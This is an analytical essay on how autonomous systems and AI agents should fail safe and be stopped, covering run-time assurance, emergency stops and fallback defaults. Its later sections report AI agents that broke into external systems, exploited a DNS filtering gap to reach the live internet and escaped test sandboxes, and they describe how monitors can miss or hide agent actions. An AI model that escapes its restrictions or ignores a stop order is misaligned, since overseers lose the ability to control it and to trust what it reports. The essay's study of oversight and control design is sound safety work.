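If *b* is the state in which the agent started, the penalty also covers changes that other people make, so the agent has a reason to prevent them. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed an *inaction baseline* instead. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes this as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. This baseline removes the reason to interfere with others, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might then put it back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

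*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, instead compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Alexander Turner and colleagues also used a step-by-step comparison in attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.

With a step-by-step baseline, halting never incurs a penalty, because when the agent does nothing, *s* and *b* are the same and *d* is zero. This holds even if the agent has moved 6,000 of 10,000 accounts or has billions of dollars in open positions, so the penalty cannot show when stopping is harmful.

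Krakovna and colleagues recognised a related problem with using inaction as the baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent faces no penalty for damage the crash would have caused anyway, such as spilled coffee. They suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but find it hard to define one that works for every task. The equivalent might be finishing the current region for the migration, or closing positions gradually for a trading program. Somebody who understands the task has to specify this in advance, much as an airline prepares a route for an engine failure.

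### Can an agent repair its own mistakes?

Halting an agent at its first error can end a run that would have recovered, because agents correct many of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) counted the errors that agents repaired without outside help in recorded runs. They repaired 659 of 1,202 errors (55%) on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, and 66 of 201 (33%) on web tasks. When an agent on OSWorld visibly recognised its error, it usually recovered within two more steps.

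A harness that stopped at every error would have prevented all of these repairs, but it would also have kept the agents from building further work on errors they never fixed. Those were about half of the errors on the desktop and two thirds of those on the web. The percentages count a mistyped search the same as a deleted file, so they are much stronger evidence for letting an agent continue while it is reading or drafting than while it is sending payments.

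Resuming after an interruption is difficult too. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted agents built on six models during web tasks by adding to, revising or partly withdrawing the user's request. Even capable agents often continued on outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile their earlier changes with the new request. An agent that resumes a migration after a pause should therefore first check which accounts are in which system, since its record of the earlier steps may be out of date.

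## Who should carry out the fallback when the AI itself is at fault?

Ending a task well takes knowledge of the task. A car's planner has the map and the positions of nearby traffic, and a software agent that is moving customer accounts has the most complete information about what it has finished. But if the planner or the agent has itself gone wrong, nobody should rely on it, even though it has the most information.

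Mohan (2018), in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, notes that people usually rely on the driver to handle failures nobody anticipated, and that automated driving removes this fallback. One solution is to give the job to a much simpler system that is separate from the main one.

### How the Simplex design works

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose thesis Sha supervised, explains it as a way of combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has four parts:

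- **The complex controller** does the job in normal operation. It may be a neural network or other software that engineers cannot fully verify.
- **The monitor** tracks the state of the machine and predicts where the next command would take it.
- **The switching rule** determines when the complex controller loses control.
- **The backup controller** does only what is needed to keep the machine safe, and is simple enough for engineers to verify.

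In each control cycle, the complex controller proposes a command, and a monitor checks whether the backup could still recover from the resulting state. If it could, the command goes through; otherwise, the backup takes over. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a system that always rejects a command that might lead to instability and gives any other command "the benefit of doubt". The monitor therefore does not have to work out whether a command is the right one, which could be as hard as the task itself.

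Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight-control programs. Boeing wrote the normal one specifically for the 777. The secondary one is based on control laws from the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal program, the aircraft should stay within the limits that the secondary program can handle.

Engineers call the general approach run-time assurance, and the industry standard ASTM F3269 applies it to complex unmanned aircraft. According to *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022), the monitor must be independent of the system it checks, simpler than that system, and less likely to fail.

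### When must the backup take over?

The backup must take over while it still has enough room to act. If a drone is flying at 12 m/s towards a boundary it must not cross, and its backup controller can brake at 4 m/s², the drone needs 12²/(2 × 4) = 18 metres to stop.

Letting the complex controller continue until the drone is 18 metres from the boundary, the distance it needs to stop, can be unsafe because the monitor checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks every half second, and at one check the drone is 30 metres away. The monitor calculates 12 metres to spare and leaves the complex controller in charge. If the faulty controller then accelerates at 4 m/s², the drone covers 6.5 metres before the next check and reaches 14 m/s. It now needs 24.5 metres to stop and has only 23.5, so it crosses the boundary at about 10 km/h, even though the backup brakes perfectly.

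*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a switching test that prevents this. The monitor calculates what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the backup ran from then on. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses a similar rule, in which the backup takes over if the machine could leave its safe region within the next update period. For the drone, the worst case is 6.5 metres of acceleration followed by 24.5 metres of braking, so the backup must take over at 31 metres.

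The distance depends on how often the monitor checks and how capable the backup is. The table assumes the same speed and worst-case acceleration throughout.

| Backup | Time between checks | Takes over at |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 4 m/s² | 0.2 s | 23 m |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 31 m |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | 0.5 s | 56 m |
| Cuts the motors at a height of 100 m | 0.5 s | 70 m |

In the last row, the drone would fall for about 4.5 seconds without air resistance, while still moving forward. A crude backup is easier to verify than a sophisticated one, but it has to take over earlier, which leaves the complex controller less space to operate in.

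### What the backup depends on

Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple component (protection). The simple component must run on time (timeliness). It must also work correctly despite the faults the design is meant to cover (fault tolerance).

These conditions are easy to break by accident. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup run correctly in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the complex controller, one crash can disable all three.

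A backup can also fail because it makes the same mistake as the main system. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that running several copies of a component gives little protection against design faults, and that such shared faults are common in components that use machine learning. If a neural network overlooks cyclists, a second copy of it will too. The paper therefore favours backups that use different algorithms or different sensors.

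Engineers disagree about how much they have to prove in advance. One school, described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, verifies the backup, the monitor and the switching logic thoroughly before use. Another assumes nothing about the backup and checks each plan it produces during operation. If a new plan fails, the system reverts to the last safe one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that this second method is safe, even with a neural network as the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes produced unsafe commands. The method's safety depends on the check, which has to predict correctly what a plan will do.

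### NASA's monitor for small drones

Ancel and colleagues at NASA built an independent monitor for an eight-rotor drone with an ordinary commercial autopilot. The monitor tracked the battery, motors, vibration, satellite navigation, radio link, wind and distance to buildings. A separate unit called Safeguard, on its own hardware, continuously calculated where the drone would land if it lost all power. If that point was outside the permitted area, Safeguard raised an alarm.

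The monitor could ask the autopilot for three manoeuvres. If several hazards occurred together, the response with the highest priority won.

| Hazard | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation lost or battery nearly empty | Land immediately | 1 |
| Pilot's radio link lost | Fly to an assigned landing place | 2 |
| Obstacle too close | Hover | 3 |
| None | Continue | 4 |

For a possible loss of control, the monitor combined how likely the drone was to fail with how likely it was to kill or seriously injure somebody if it fell. The second estimate took into account how many people were below and whether they were under a roof. On a test flight in March 2022, simulated high winds put the chance of losing control at 10%. At one point the estimated chance of a casualty was 31%, and the monitor recommended returning to the launch site. Further along, where a building would have sheltered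 the people below, the estimate dropped to zero and the monitor recommended continuing.

Before sending a command, the system checked that the autopilot could carry it out in its current state. For example, it would not order a hover if the autopilot reported a navigation fault.

Ancel and colleagues first tested the risk model on 92 simulated cases. The first run exposed a design error, and every case passed after they corrected it. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports the flight tests. In 61 flights, the system only logged its recommendations. In another 54, flown between July 2022 and October 2023, it could command the autopilot, and a pilot took over after each response to fly the drone past the hazard. The autopilot responded almost immediately, and it responded as expected in nearly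 all cases.

On one of these flights, the drone hovered twice because it was too close to a building, then turned towards its assigned landing place because a crowd was below. Later it was between two buildings and above a denser crowd. Of hovering and landing immediately, the monitor selected landing because it had the higher priority. Landing there may be better than letting a failing drone fly on over the crowd, but none of the three manoeuvres looked for a clear spot nearby.

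The buildings and crowds were virtual, and the researchers did not damage the drone's motors or autopilot. The tests therefore show that the monitor detected simulated hazards and chose the response its rules prescribed, but not how many injuries it would prevent.

A more important limit is that only the monitor was independent. The autopilot still flew every manoeuvre, so if it could no longer control the drone, the order to land would have gone to the component that had failed. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full version would need a separate, highly assured controller for this case.

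### A separate system for stopping a car

Road engineers disagree about whether the automated driving system (ADS) should carry out its own fallback. Under the ISO standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, as quoted by Brettin and colleagues, the manoeuvre is a function within the ADS and is "not performed by a dedicated system". They propose using a dedicated system for remotely operated cars. If a car loses its remote operator at a construction site that its ADS cannot handle, relying on the same ADS to stop safely there would be paradoxical.

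ISO's arrangement works well if a tyre bursts or one of several sensors fails, because the ADS can still judge the situation, but it works badly if that judgement fails. In the Cruise crash, for example, the dragging ended only because of a much cruder signal, the mismatched wheel speeds.

SAE's "failure mitigation strategy" is a function of the vehicle, not the ADS, but without the ADS the vehicle may have very little information about its surroundings. Brettin and colleagues reject driver-assistance functions as a substitute because the designers of those functions assumed that a human would supervise them. They also cite a British standard, BSI Flex 1886, which describes stopping in a straight line as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

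In *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, Ackermann (2023) develops Safe Halt, a separate system that takes over if the car's main planner or main sensors fail. While everything is working, the planner keeps preparing an emergency path to a suitable stopping place, with a maximum speed for each point along it. After a failure, Safe Halt follows this path, using its own long-range and short-range sensors to check that the way is clear. It may drive more slowly than the planned maximum speeds but never faster.

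The extra sensors matter because a stored path soon goes out of date. A car braking from 50 km/h stops within a few seconds, so a path planned just before the failure is probably still clear. Driving 300 metres to a parking bay at that speed takes more than 20 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to step into the road. According to Ackermann, several earlier designs relied on the last available sensor data, which limited them to stopping at once or made a longer manoeuvre riskier.

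Ackermann's version met its specified requirements in tests and covers a large share of the possible combinations of faults, but it still needs working brakes and steering. He recommends further validation in public traffic. Events such as lightning and deliberate electromagnetic pulses could disable many systems at once, and *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes them as hard to address with redundancy alone. In *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver*, Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues (2020) work on an emergency stop for arbitrary electrical and electronic failures.

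### Is the fault outside the agent, or is it the agent?

These designs come from vehicles, so applying them to software agents relies on analogy. Sha gives one example from ordinary software, though. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one is known to be correct. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, change or delete any. The component then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, and the worst outcome is a delay.

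An agent's harness can copy part of this by limiting what the agent can change and checking the results itself. But for most agent tasks, such as negotiating with a supplier, no slow, simple program can do the whole job, so the backup usually has to end the task instead of completing it.

Whether an agent needs a backup at all depends on what has gone wrong.

| | Fault outside the agent | Doubt about the agent |
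|---|---|---|
| Examples | A payment service is down, the budget has run out, the user cancels the task | The agent has changed accounts outside its task, or its report contradicts the harness's log |
| Who ends the task | The agent, within a time limit | A separate routine that people approved in advance |
| The agent's permissions | Continue until it has wound down | End at once |

If a payment service goes down, the agent is still the best candidate to wind down its own work. It has the details in its context, and nothing suggests that the outage has made its judgement worse. Taking away its permissions would stop it from using what it knows, for no benefit.

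If the agent itself may be at fault, its knowledge is no longer reliable. The Replit agent, for example, was wrong about whether a rollback was possible. People can still ask the agent what it was doing, but they should check its answer against the log.

Switching to the separate routine can be justified well before there is proof that the agent is at fault. Suppose a check fails during the account migration. The agent can wind down cleanly if it is sound, but if it is faulty, it will damage another 500 accounts while trying. The separate routine leaves 20 accounts for staff to sort out by hand in either case. If every account counts equally, the routine is the better choice once the chance that the agent is at fault exceeds 20/500, or 4%. If the routine left 200 accounts to sort out, the threshold would be 40%.

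It is often unclear from a failed check whether the agent or something else is at fault. If the totals in a migration disagree, the new billing system may have dropped some records, or the agent may have misread a field. An outside fault can also give reason to doubt the agent, since false data may lead it to make bad decisions. In unclear cases, it makes sense to suspend the agent's permissions first and restore them if somebody finds the cause elsewhere. This causes little disruption if a person can look within minutes, but more if the task cannot wait.

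### How a separate routine could tidy up

The routine should first make sure that the agent can no longer act, because if both are active, they may each refund the same customer. A mild version of this problem occurred in NASA's drone tests. On one flight the radio signal to the ground station weakened, and the autopilot's built-in failsafe sent the drone towards a landing place before the monitor had issued any command. Ancel and colleagues list coordinating independent decision-making functions as a subject for further work.

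The routine should then wait for any running tool calls to finish, compare the log with the actual state of the accounts, and complete or reverse the current batch. It should refer any mismatches to a person. None of these steps requires a language model, and people can test them before the migration begins.

The switching test also applies to software agents. Before each tool call, the harness can check whether the routine could still clean up if the agent made the call and then lost its permissions. In the migration, the harness might keep copies of the 100 accounts in the current batch and start the next batch only after checking the current one. The routine would then never have more than 100 accounts to restore. If the harness checked only every ten minutes while the agent migrated 100 accounts a minute, the routine might have to restore 1,000.

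Some calls, such as sending an email, fail this test no matter how often the harness checks. People have to authorize such calls in advance, either individually or through a rule they have approved.

Sha's three properties apply here too. The fallback routine needs its own credentials, which the agent cannot use or change, and it should run on a machine that stays up if the harness crashes. A second copy of the same model would be a poor backup because it could repeat the mistake that triggered the fallback.

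### Does a simple routine know enough?

However, a simple routine may do harm because it lacks context. It can detect that a region is only partly moved, but not that the company will bill that region tonight. Reversing the batch might be correct according to the log and still cause hundreds of billing errors. Even a faulty agent might have avoided them.

Preparation can supply much of the missing knowledge. Just as a crew chooses an alternate airport before departure, an agent can record an undo plan before it acts. For each step, the plan would list:

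- what is about to change, and its present value,
- how to reverse or compensate for the change, and until when this is possible,
- how to confirm whether the change took effect, and
- any deadline or person that the step affects, such as tonight's billing run.

Safe Halt divides the work in the same way. The main planner chooses the stopping place while it is still working properly, and the simpler system only has to get there. The harness could also use the method of Mehmood and colleagues and allow a new action only after the plan for undoing it has passed a check. If the plan fails the check, the agent does not act, and the last accepted plan remains in force.

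This reply is weakest if the agent was already faulty when it wrote the plan. If it confused two customer numbers, it may have changed the wrong account and also recorded the wrong account to restore. A consistency check would find nothing wrong because the plan and the action would match. The harness can reduce this risk by saving the old values itself, but it cannot easily verify the parts of the plan that depend on understanding the task, such as whom to warn.

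Plans also go out of date as customers keep using their accounts, so the routine must check the current state before it restores anything, much as Safe Halt needs its own sensors. If the routine finds a change that the plan doesn't cover, it should leave that account alone and report it.

An undo plan covers only the effects somebody expected. If an agent's database change also makes another company's software send invoices, the plan will probably not cover them.

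Some tasks need skill right up to the end. A thermostat can take over a greenhouse from an agent because keeping the temperature steady is simple. Closing Knight Capital's unwanted positions was harder, because a fixed routine that sold everything at once or held everything could have added to the loss. For tasks like this, the backup has to be a person who can do the job, and the operator has to make sure that person is available before the agent starts.

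## What should an autonomous AI system do by default?

When a car detects trouble and nobody tells it what to do, its default is usually to stop. An aircraft's default is to fly on until it can land. A software agent has at least five options:

- **Halt.** It takes no further action.
- **Hold the last good state.** It keeps existing services running as they are and changes nothing.
- **Reverse.** It undoes recent changes to get back to an earlier state.
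- **Hand over to a person.** It asks somebody to decide and waits for the answer.
- **Continue with reduced powers.** It keeps working with fewer permissions or a simpler method.

Finance, medicine, cloud computing and AI development already use these defaults, so there is some evidence about when each one works.

### Halt: cancelling every open order

Halting is right when leaving a task unfinished does little harm and taking another action could do a lot. A faulty trading program is one example, since every order it sends may lose money. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, therefore requires trading firms to have "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use.

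To prepare for this, a firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so that it can cancel the right ones. Its compliance staff must always be in contact with somebody who can use the kill function. Once a year, the firm must also test its systems and controls, including the kill function, at twice the highest volumes of the previous six months.

According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU securities regulator's answer to a question about the rule, a firm must be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately with a single decision, though it does not need one button that covers all its systems. If a firm's own systems cannot delete its orders, the exchange can do so at the firm's request under Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*.

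Article 12 covers only unfilled orders, so it leaves the firm's existing positions in place. Suppose a firm has bought £10 million of shares and placed an order to sell index futures of the same value, to protect itself if the market falls. If a halt cancels all its orders before the futures order is filled, the firm still owns the shares but has no protection, and a 2% fall costs it about £200,000. Knight Capital had a far larger version of this problem in 2012, when it was left with billions of dollars of unwanted positions.

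Under RTS 6, a firm must set limits on the positions an algorithm can build up and on the price, value and number of its orders before deploying it. These limits reduce what the algorithm can leave behind. The regulation's business continuity rules also call for arrangements to manage outstanding orders and positions. A developer can similarly limit what a software agent leaves behind, for example by allowing it no more than three unfinished payments at a time.

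### Hold the last good state: Amazon's servers

People need some services to keep running even when nobody can change their settings. One example is Amazon's EC2, which rents out virtual servers. *Static stability using Availability Zones*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, explains that EC2 has two parts. The *control plane* makes changes, such as launching a server or adding a security rule. The *data plane* does the daily work of existing servers, such as routing their traffic. The control plane is more complex, so it is more likely to fail.

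Amazon keeps a copy of the routing information on each physical machine. If the control plane fails, customers may be unable to launch new servers, but the existing ones keep working with the last settings they received. Amazon calls this "static stability".

Holding the last state is right if that state was good and goes out of date slowly, but it fails when a machine misses an important update. Suppose a company discovers an intruder and adds a security rule to block them just as the control plane fails. A machine that has not received the rule will keep letting the intruder in. Holding the last state can preserve access that the company has just withdrawn, which is the opposite of what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by a fail-safe default.

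The approach also requires spare capacity. Amazon runs many services in three separate groups of data centres, called Availability Zones, with 50% more capacity than the services need. A service that needs 60 servers runs on 90, with 30 in each zone. When one zone fails, the service "does nothing", in Amazon's words, because the 60 servers it needs are still running.

By contrast, a fallback that changes how a system behaves can spread the fault. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* describes a network timeout that causes a system to refresh its entire configuration, which puts an unexpected load on another component. Waymo's robotaxis had a similar problem when a power cut made many of them request remote confirmation at once. AWS's *Static stability* concludes that the most reliable ways to recover require the fewest changes. During an outage, an agent that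 manages servers should therefore be slow to start large repairs, such as restarting hundreds of machines.

### Reverse: revoking trades

A system should undo a change if the earlier state was good, nobody has yet relied on the change, and the system has the power to undo it. An exchange sometimes has this power over trades. Under Article 18 of the European Commission's regulation on trading venues, an exchange can cancel or revoke transactions if its trading system or its mechanisms for managing sharp price movements malfunction.

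An exchange can do this because both sides of a trade have accepted its rules. An agent that has paid a supplier cannot take the money back from the supplier's bank account, so it can only ask for a refund.

Even an exchange cannot reverse what people did between a trade and its cancellation. Suppose a trader buys shares at £10 and sells them to somebody else at £10.20. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold shares it does not own. If the price has risen to £11 by then, the trader has to buy replacements and loses 80p a share instead of making 20p. The longer a system waits before it reverses a change, the more of these knock-on effects there are.

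An automatic reversal also depends on a correct diagnosis. Knight's staff increased the firm's losses by restoring earlier software that did not suit the orders coming in. An agent should therefore reverse a change automatically only if a test can confirm that the earlier state still works.

### Hand over to a person: OpenAI's 30-minute rule

A handover works if the recipient can respond in time and knows enough to decide. OpenAI uses a handover to monitor its own AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A software classifier checks the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). If something looks suspicious, automated investigators examine what the agent has done with its tools, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around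 safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a useful default because it favors pausing when staff are unsure. But the process can take an hour, long enough for the agent in the billing migration to move 6,000 accounts. It also adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

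The person also has to be ready to intervene. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust the treatment automatically. It recommends that manufacturers allow for the user's reaction time, access to the controls and training, and check that users can do what the fallback requires. People who rarely intervene may trust the device too much, pay less attention to the patient and lose their skills.

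Automation can also hide a problem until it becomes too large to handle. For example, a ventilator may keep a patient's blood oxygen normal by supplying more and more oxygen as their lungs get worse. When the ventilator reaches its limit, the staff take over a much sicker patient than they expected. The FDA therefore wants devices to show how much treatment they have been giving and to warn users when they are approaching a safe limit. An agent that hands over a task should similarly report how many times it has retried or worked around the fault.

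### Continue with reduced powers: insulin pumps

An automatic insulin pump uses a glucose sensor to adjust its dose. If the sensor disconnects and the pump cannot resolve the problem, it can notify the user and keep delivering the drug at a predetermined level, as the FDA describes. Insulin pumps commonly do this by returning to a preset background rate. The pump stops adjusting the dose but keeps delivering the background insulin that the patient cannot go without.

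Stopping insulin for long would be dangerous, because the body needs some all day. Holding the last rate could be worse, because that rate may have been right only for a short time. Suppose the preset rate is 1 unit an hour, but the pump has temporarily raised it to 4 because the user has just eaten. If the sensor fails and the pump holds that rate for three hours, the user receives 12 units instead of 3, which could cause dangerously low blood sugar.

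This default suits a function that must continue and that a simpler method can perform well enough until somebody fixes the fault. It fails if the simpler method is wrong for the circumstances. For example, a preset dose does not adjust for exercise, illness or meals, and a user who sleeps through the alert may depend on it all night.

Returning to normal operation also needs care. If the user has injected insulin by hand and the pump has no record of it, the pump may give too much when the sensor comes back. The FDA recommends that a device ask about any treatment the user has given before it resumes automatic control. A payment agent should likewise ask staff whether they paid any bills while it was restricted.

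The FDA's advice is not legally binding and contains few specific recommendations on machine learning. The agency expects manufacturers who use machine learning to discuss their plans with it.

### What does the EU AI Act mean by a "safe state"?

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include some AI used in hiring, medical devices and electricity supply. It leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own regulations. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it, using a stop button or something equivalent that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state" (European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, *Article 14*).

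artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the current dates of application. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, the article applies from 2 December 2027. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028. The EU had originally planned to apply the rules in August 2026 and August 2027.

The Act does not define a safe state. The term makes more sense if it includes whatever the system was controlling, because if it referred only to the software, nearly any program that stops running would qualify and the phrase would add very little. Stolte and colleagues use a definition in which a state is safe if its risk is below the level people accept. A stop button that only cuts off the AI system would then be enough for one that sorts job applications, but not for one that controls a town's heating in winter,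 unless something else keeps the heating on.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards to support the Act, including prEN 18229-1, which covers human oversight. Such a standard could define what counts as a safe state. Without that definition, each provider has to justify its own, much as a car manufacturer does in a safety case under the UN rules.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers can achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The Act's introductory text describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it detects certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. This resembles a car's response to leaving its operational design domain (ODD). But a backup could also keep the system working, and the word "may" leaves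 the choice to the provider. The Act is therefore much more definite about a person's power to stop a system than about what the system should do by default.

### Should an order to stop have exceptions?

Engineers can choose an automatic default by comparing the harm of stopping with the harm of continuing. Letting an agent make this comparison after a person has ordered it to stop is much riskier, because the agent could decide that stopping is dangerous and ignore the order.

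The main difficulty with an exception for dangerous stops is that people tend to order a stop when an agent seems to be malfunctioning, which is when its judgement is least reliable. Suppose a company gives 1,000 stop orders, 900 to sound agents and 100 to faulty ones. If an immediate stop would do serious harm in 2% of the cases with a sound agent, there are 18 justified objections. If half of the faulty agents wrongly conclude that stopping is dangerous, there are 50 unjustified ones. The exception would then produce 68 refusals, 50 of them (74%) from faulty agents. These numbers are invented, but the proportion of unjustified refusals will be high whenever faults are a common reason for stopping and immediate stops are rarely harmful.

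An unconditional stop is also easier to test. An engineer can press the stop button at many points in a task and check that no further tool calls follow. If the agent is allowed to refuse, the engineer also has to test its judgement in every kind of situation where it might.

There is still a good case for a prepared wind-down rather than an immediate halt, because the person who presses Stop may not know that a chemical reactor needs its cooling pump or that a batch of bills is half sent. Even the FAA's emergency halt to flights in September 2001 allowed for a wind-down, since it told pilots already in the air to land.

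A wind-down also makes people more willing to use the stop. Suppose an abrupt stop costs a company £10,000, and letting a faulty agent continue would cost £50,000. To minimise the expected cost, an operator should stop the agent only if the chance of a fault is above 20%. If a wind-down reduces the cost of stopping to £1,000, the threshold falls to 2%, so the operator can act on much weaker signs of trouble.

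### How can a stop be both unconditional and orderly?

An emergency stop on a factory machine overrides the machine's other functions, but how the machine stops depends on which method is safer. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of these machines, allows an emergency stop either to cut the power at once or to keep it on until the machine has come to rest. A heavy spinning drum, for instance, may stop sooner if its motor can brake it.

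A software agent could work similarly:

1. When an authorised person orders a stop, the harness immediately blocks all new tool calls from the agent.
2. A separate routine, which people have approved in advance, deals with any unfinished changes within a fixed time.
3. The agent can warn the person about the consequences, but its warning does not delay the stop.
4. A second order ends the wind-down too.

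The second order matters because the routine may also be faulty, or the person may know something that the routine's designers did not. For example, if an intruder is using the company's payment system, even a routine that only issues refunds may be too dangerous to run.

The harness also has to check who is giving the order to stop, because an attacker who could stop every agent in a hospital might do serious damage without stealing anything. Preparing agents to wind down well limits the damage from both malicious and mistaken orders.

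Both aims are hardest to meet when only the agent has the skill to end the task well. Suppose an agent is controlling a complicated chemical process, and no simpler controller or trained operator is available to take over. A person can still cut the agent off, but no design of the stop control will make the result safe. The person must then choose between trusting an agent that may be faulty and accepting the harm of an abrupt stop. People can therefore always be given unconditional power to stop an agent, but the stop will be safe only if somebody has prepared for it.

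### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped many agents at once. This was the second time in three months that it had paused development, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI paused work in research clusters where its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then moved gradually from this halt to reduced powers. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI restored a more restricted way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume.

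The September pause followed an incident on the 20th. An agent in a training run had to use a stored copy of the web, with no live internet access, to find information about a person. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent looked for other ways to get the answer. It found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. It sent the chatbot a test question about France and then 18 requests for help with the task.

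An automatic stop should have ended the run, but it did not trigger. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. That is five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rules allowed for dismissing an alert or pausing the activity. The human stop still worked, though slowly, after the automatic one failed, which shows why an automatic default and a human stop should not depend on each other.

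OpenAI later extended the stop to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It would lift the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. According to IANS, the training had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour, but the agent had still behaved that way. This is a reason to put limits in the harness and the network as well as in the training.

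As part of the testing, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days in the title run from the day of the incident, but the wider pause came later, so most of the agents were probably idle for less time.

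The main benefit was that OpenAI found and repaired weaknesses while its most capable models were not in normal use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the tests also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, which attackers could have exploited elsewhere. There is less independent evidence that OpenAI's systems are now secure. An earlier review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

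The drawbacks are harder to assess. Help Net Security reports "significant costs and delays" from OpenAI's security measures over the summer, but press coverage of the September pause does not report whether it had similar effects, how many agents stopped, or what happened to their unfinished tasks.

The pause is good evidence that a developer can stop its most advanced research for several days, but weak evidence that stopping agents in ordinary use is harmless. The developer resumed training and internal use, which suggests that customers' agents had kept running. Stopping a training run in an isolated environment leaves little behind. Stopping thousands of agents that were paying bills or managing servers would be like closing the airspace with aircraft still in flight.

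A company can estimate how much work such a stop would create. If it stops 1,000 agents and each leaves one task that takes six minutes to check, a team of ten people needs ten hours to check them all. Like the robotaxis that stopped together in Wuhan, the agents would all need help at the same time. An operator of many agents should plan for a stop of the whole fleet and decide in advance which tasks its staff will check first.

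### Defaults for four kinds of agent

The table applies when the fault lies outside the agent, for instance in a tool or a network connection. If the agent itself may be at fault, an independent backup should take over, as it does when a human stops the agent.

| Agent | Automatic default | After a person orders a stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant that only reads and drafts | Halt, and save its notes | Halt at once | Stopping leaves nothing half finished, and somebody can restart the work later |
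| Payment agent | Start no new payments, check any whose outcome is unknown, then hand over to a person | Block new payments at once, and let a separate routine check the last ones | A late payment usually does less harm than a duplicate or a payment to the wrong account |
| Cloud operations agent | Hold the last good configuration, and reverse an unfinished change if a test shows that the earlier version still works | Remove the agent's permissions at once, but leave the servers running | Customers depend on the servers, which can run for a while without the agent |
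| Process controller, such as one that heats a building or cools a reactor | Continue with reduced powers, using preset limits, and alert an operator | Switch at once to a simple independent controller, which the operator can then use to shut the process down | The physical process continues when the software stops |
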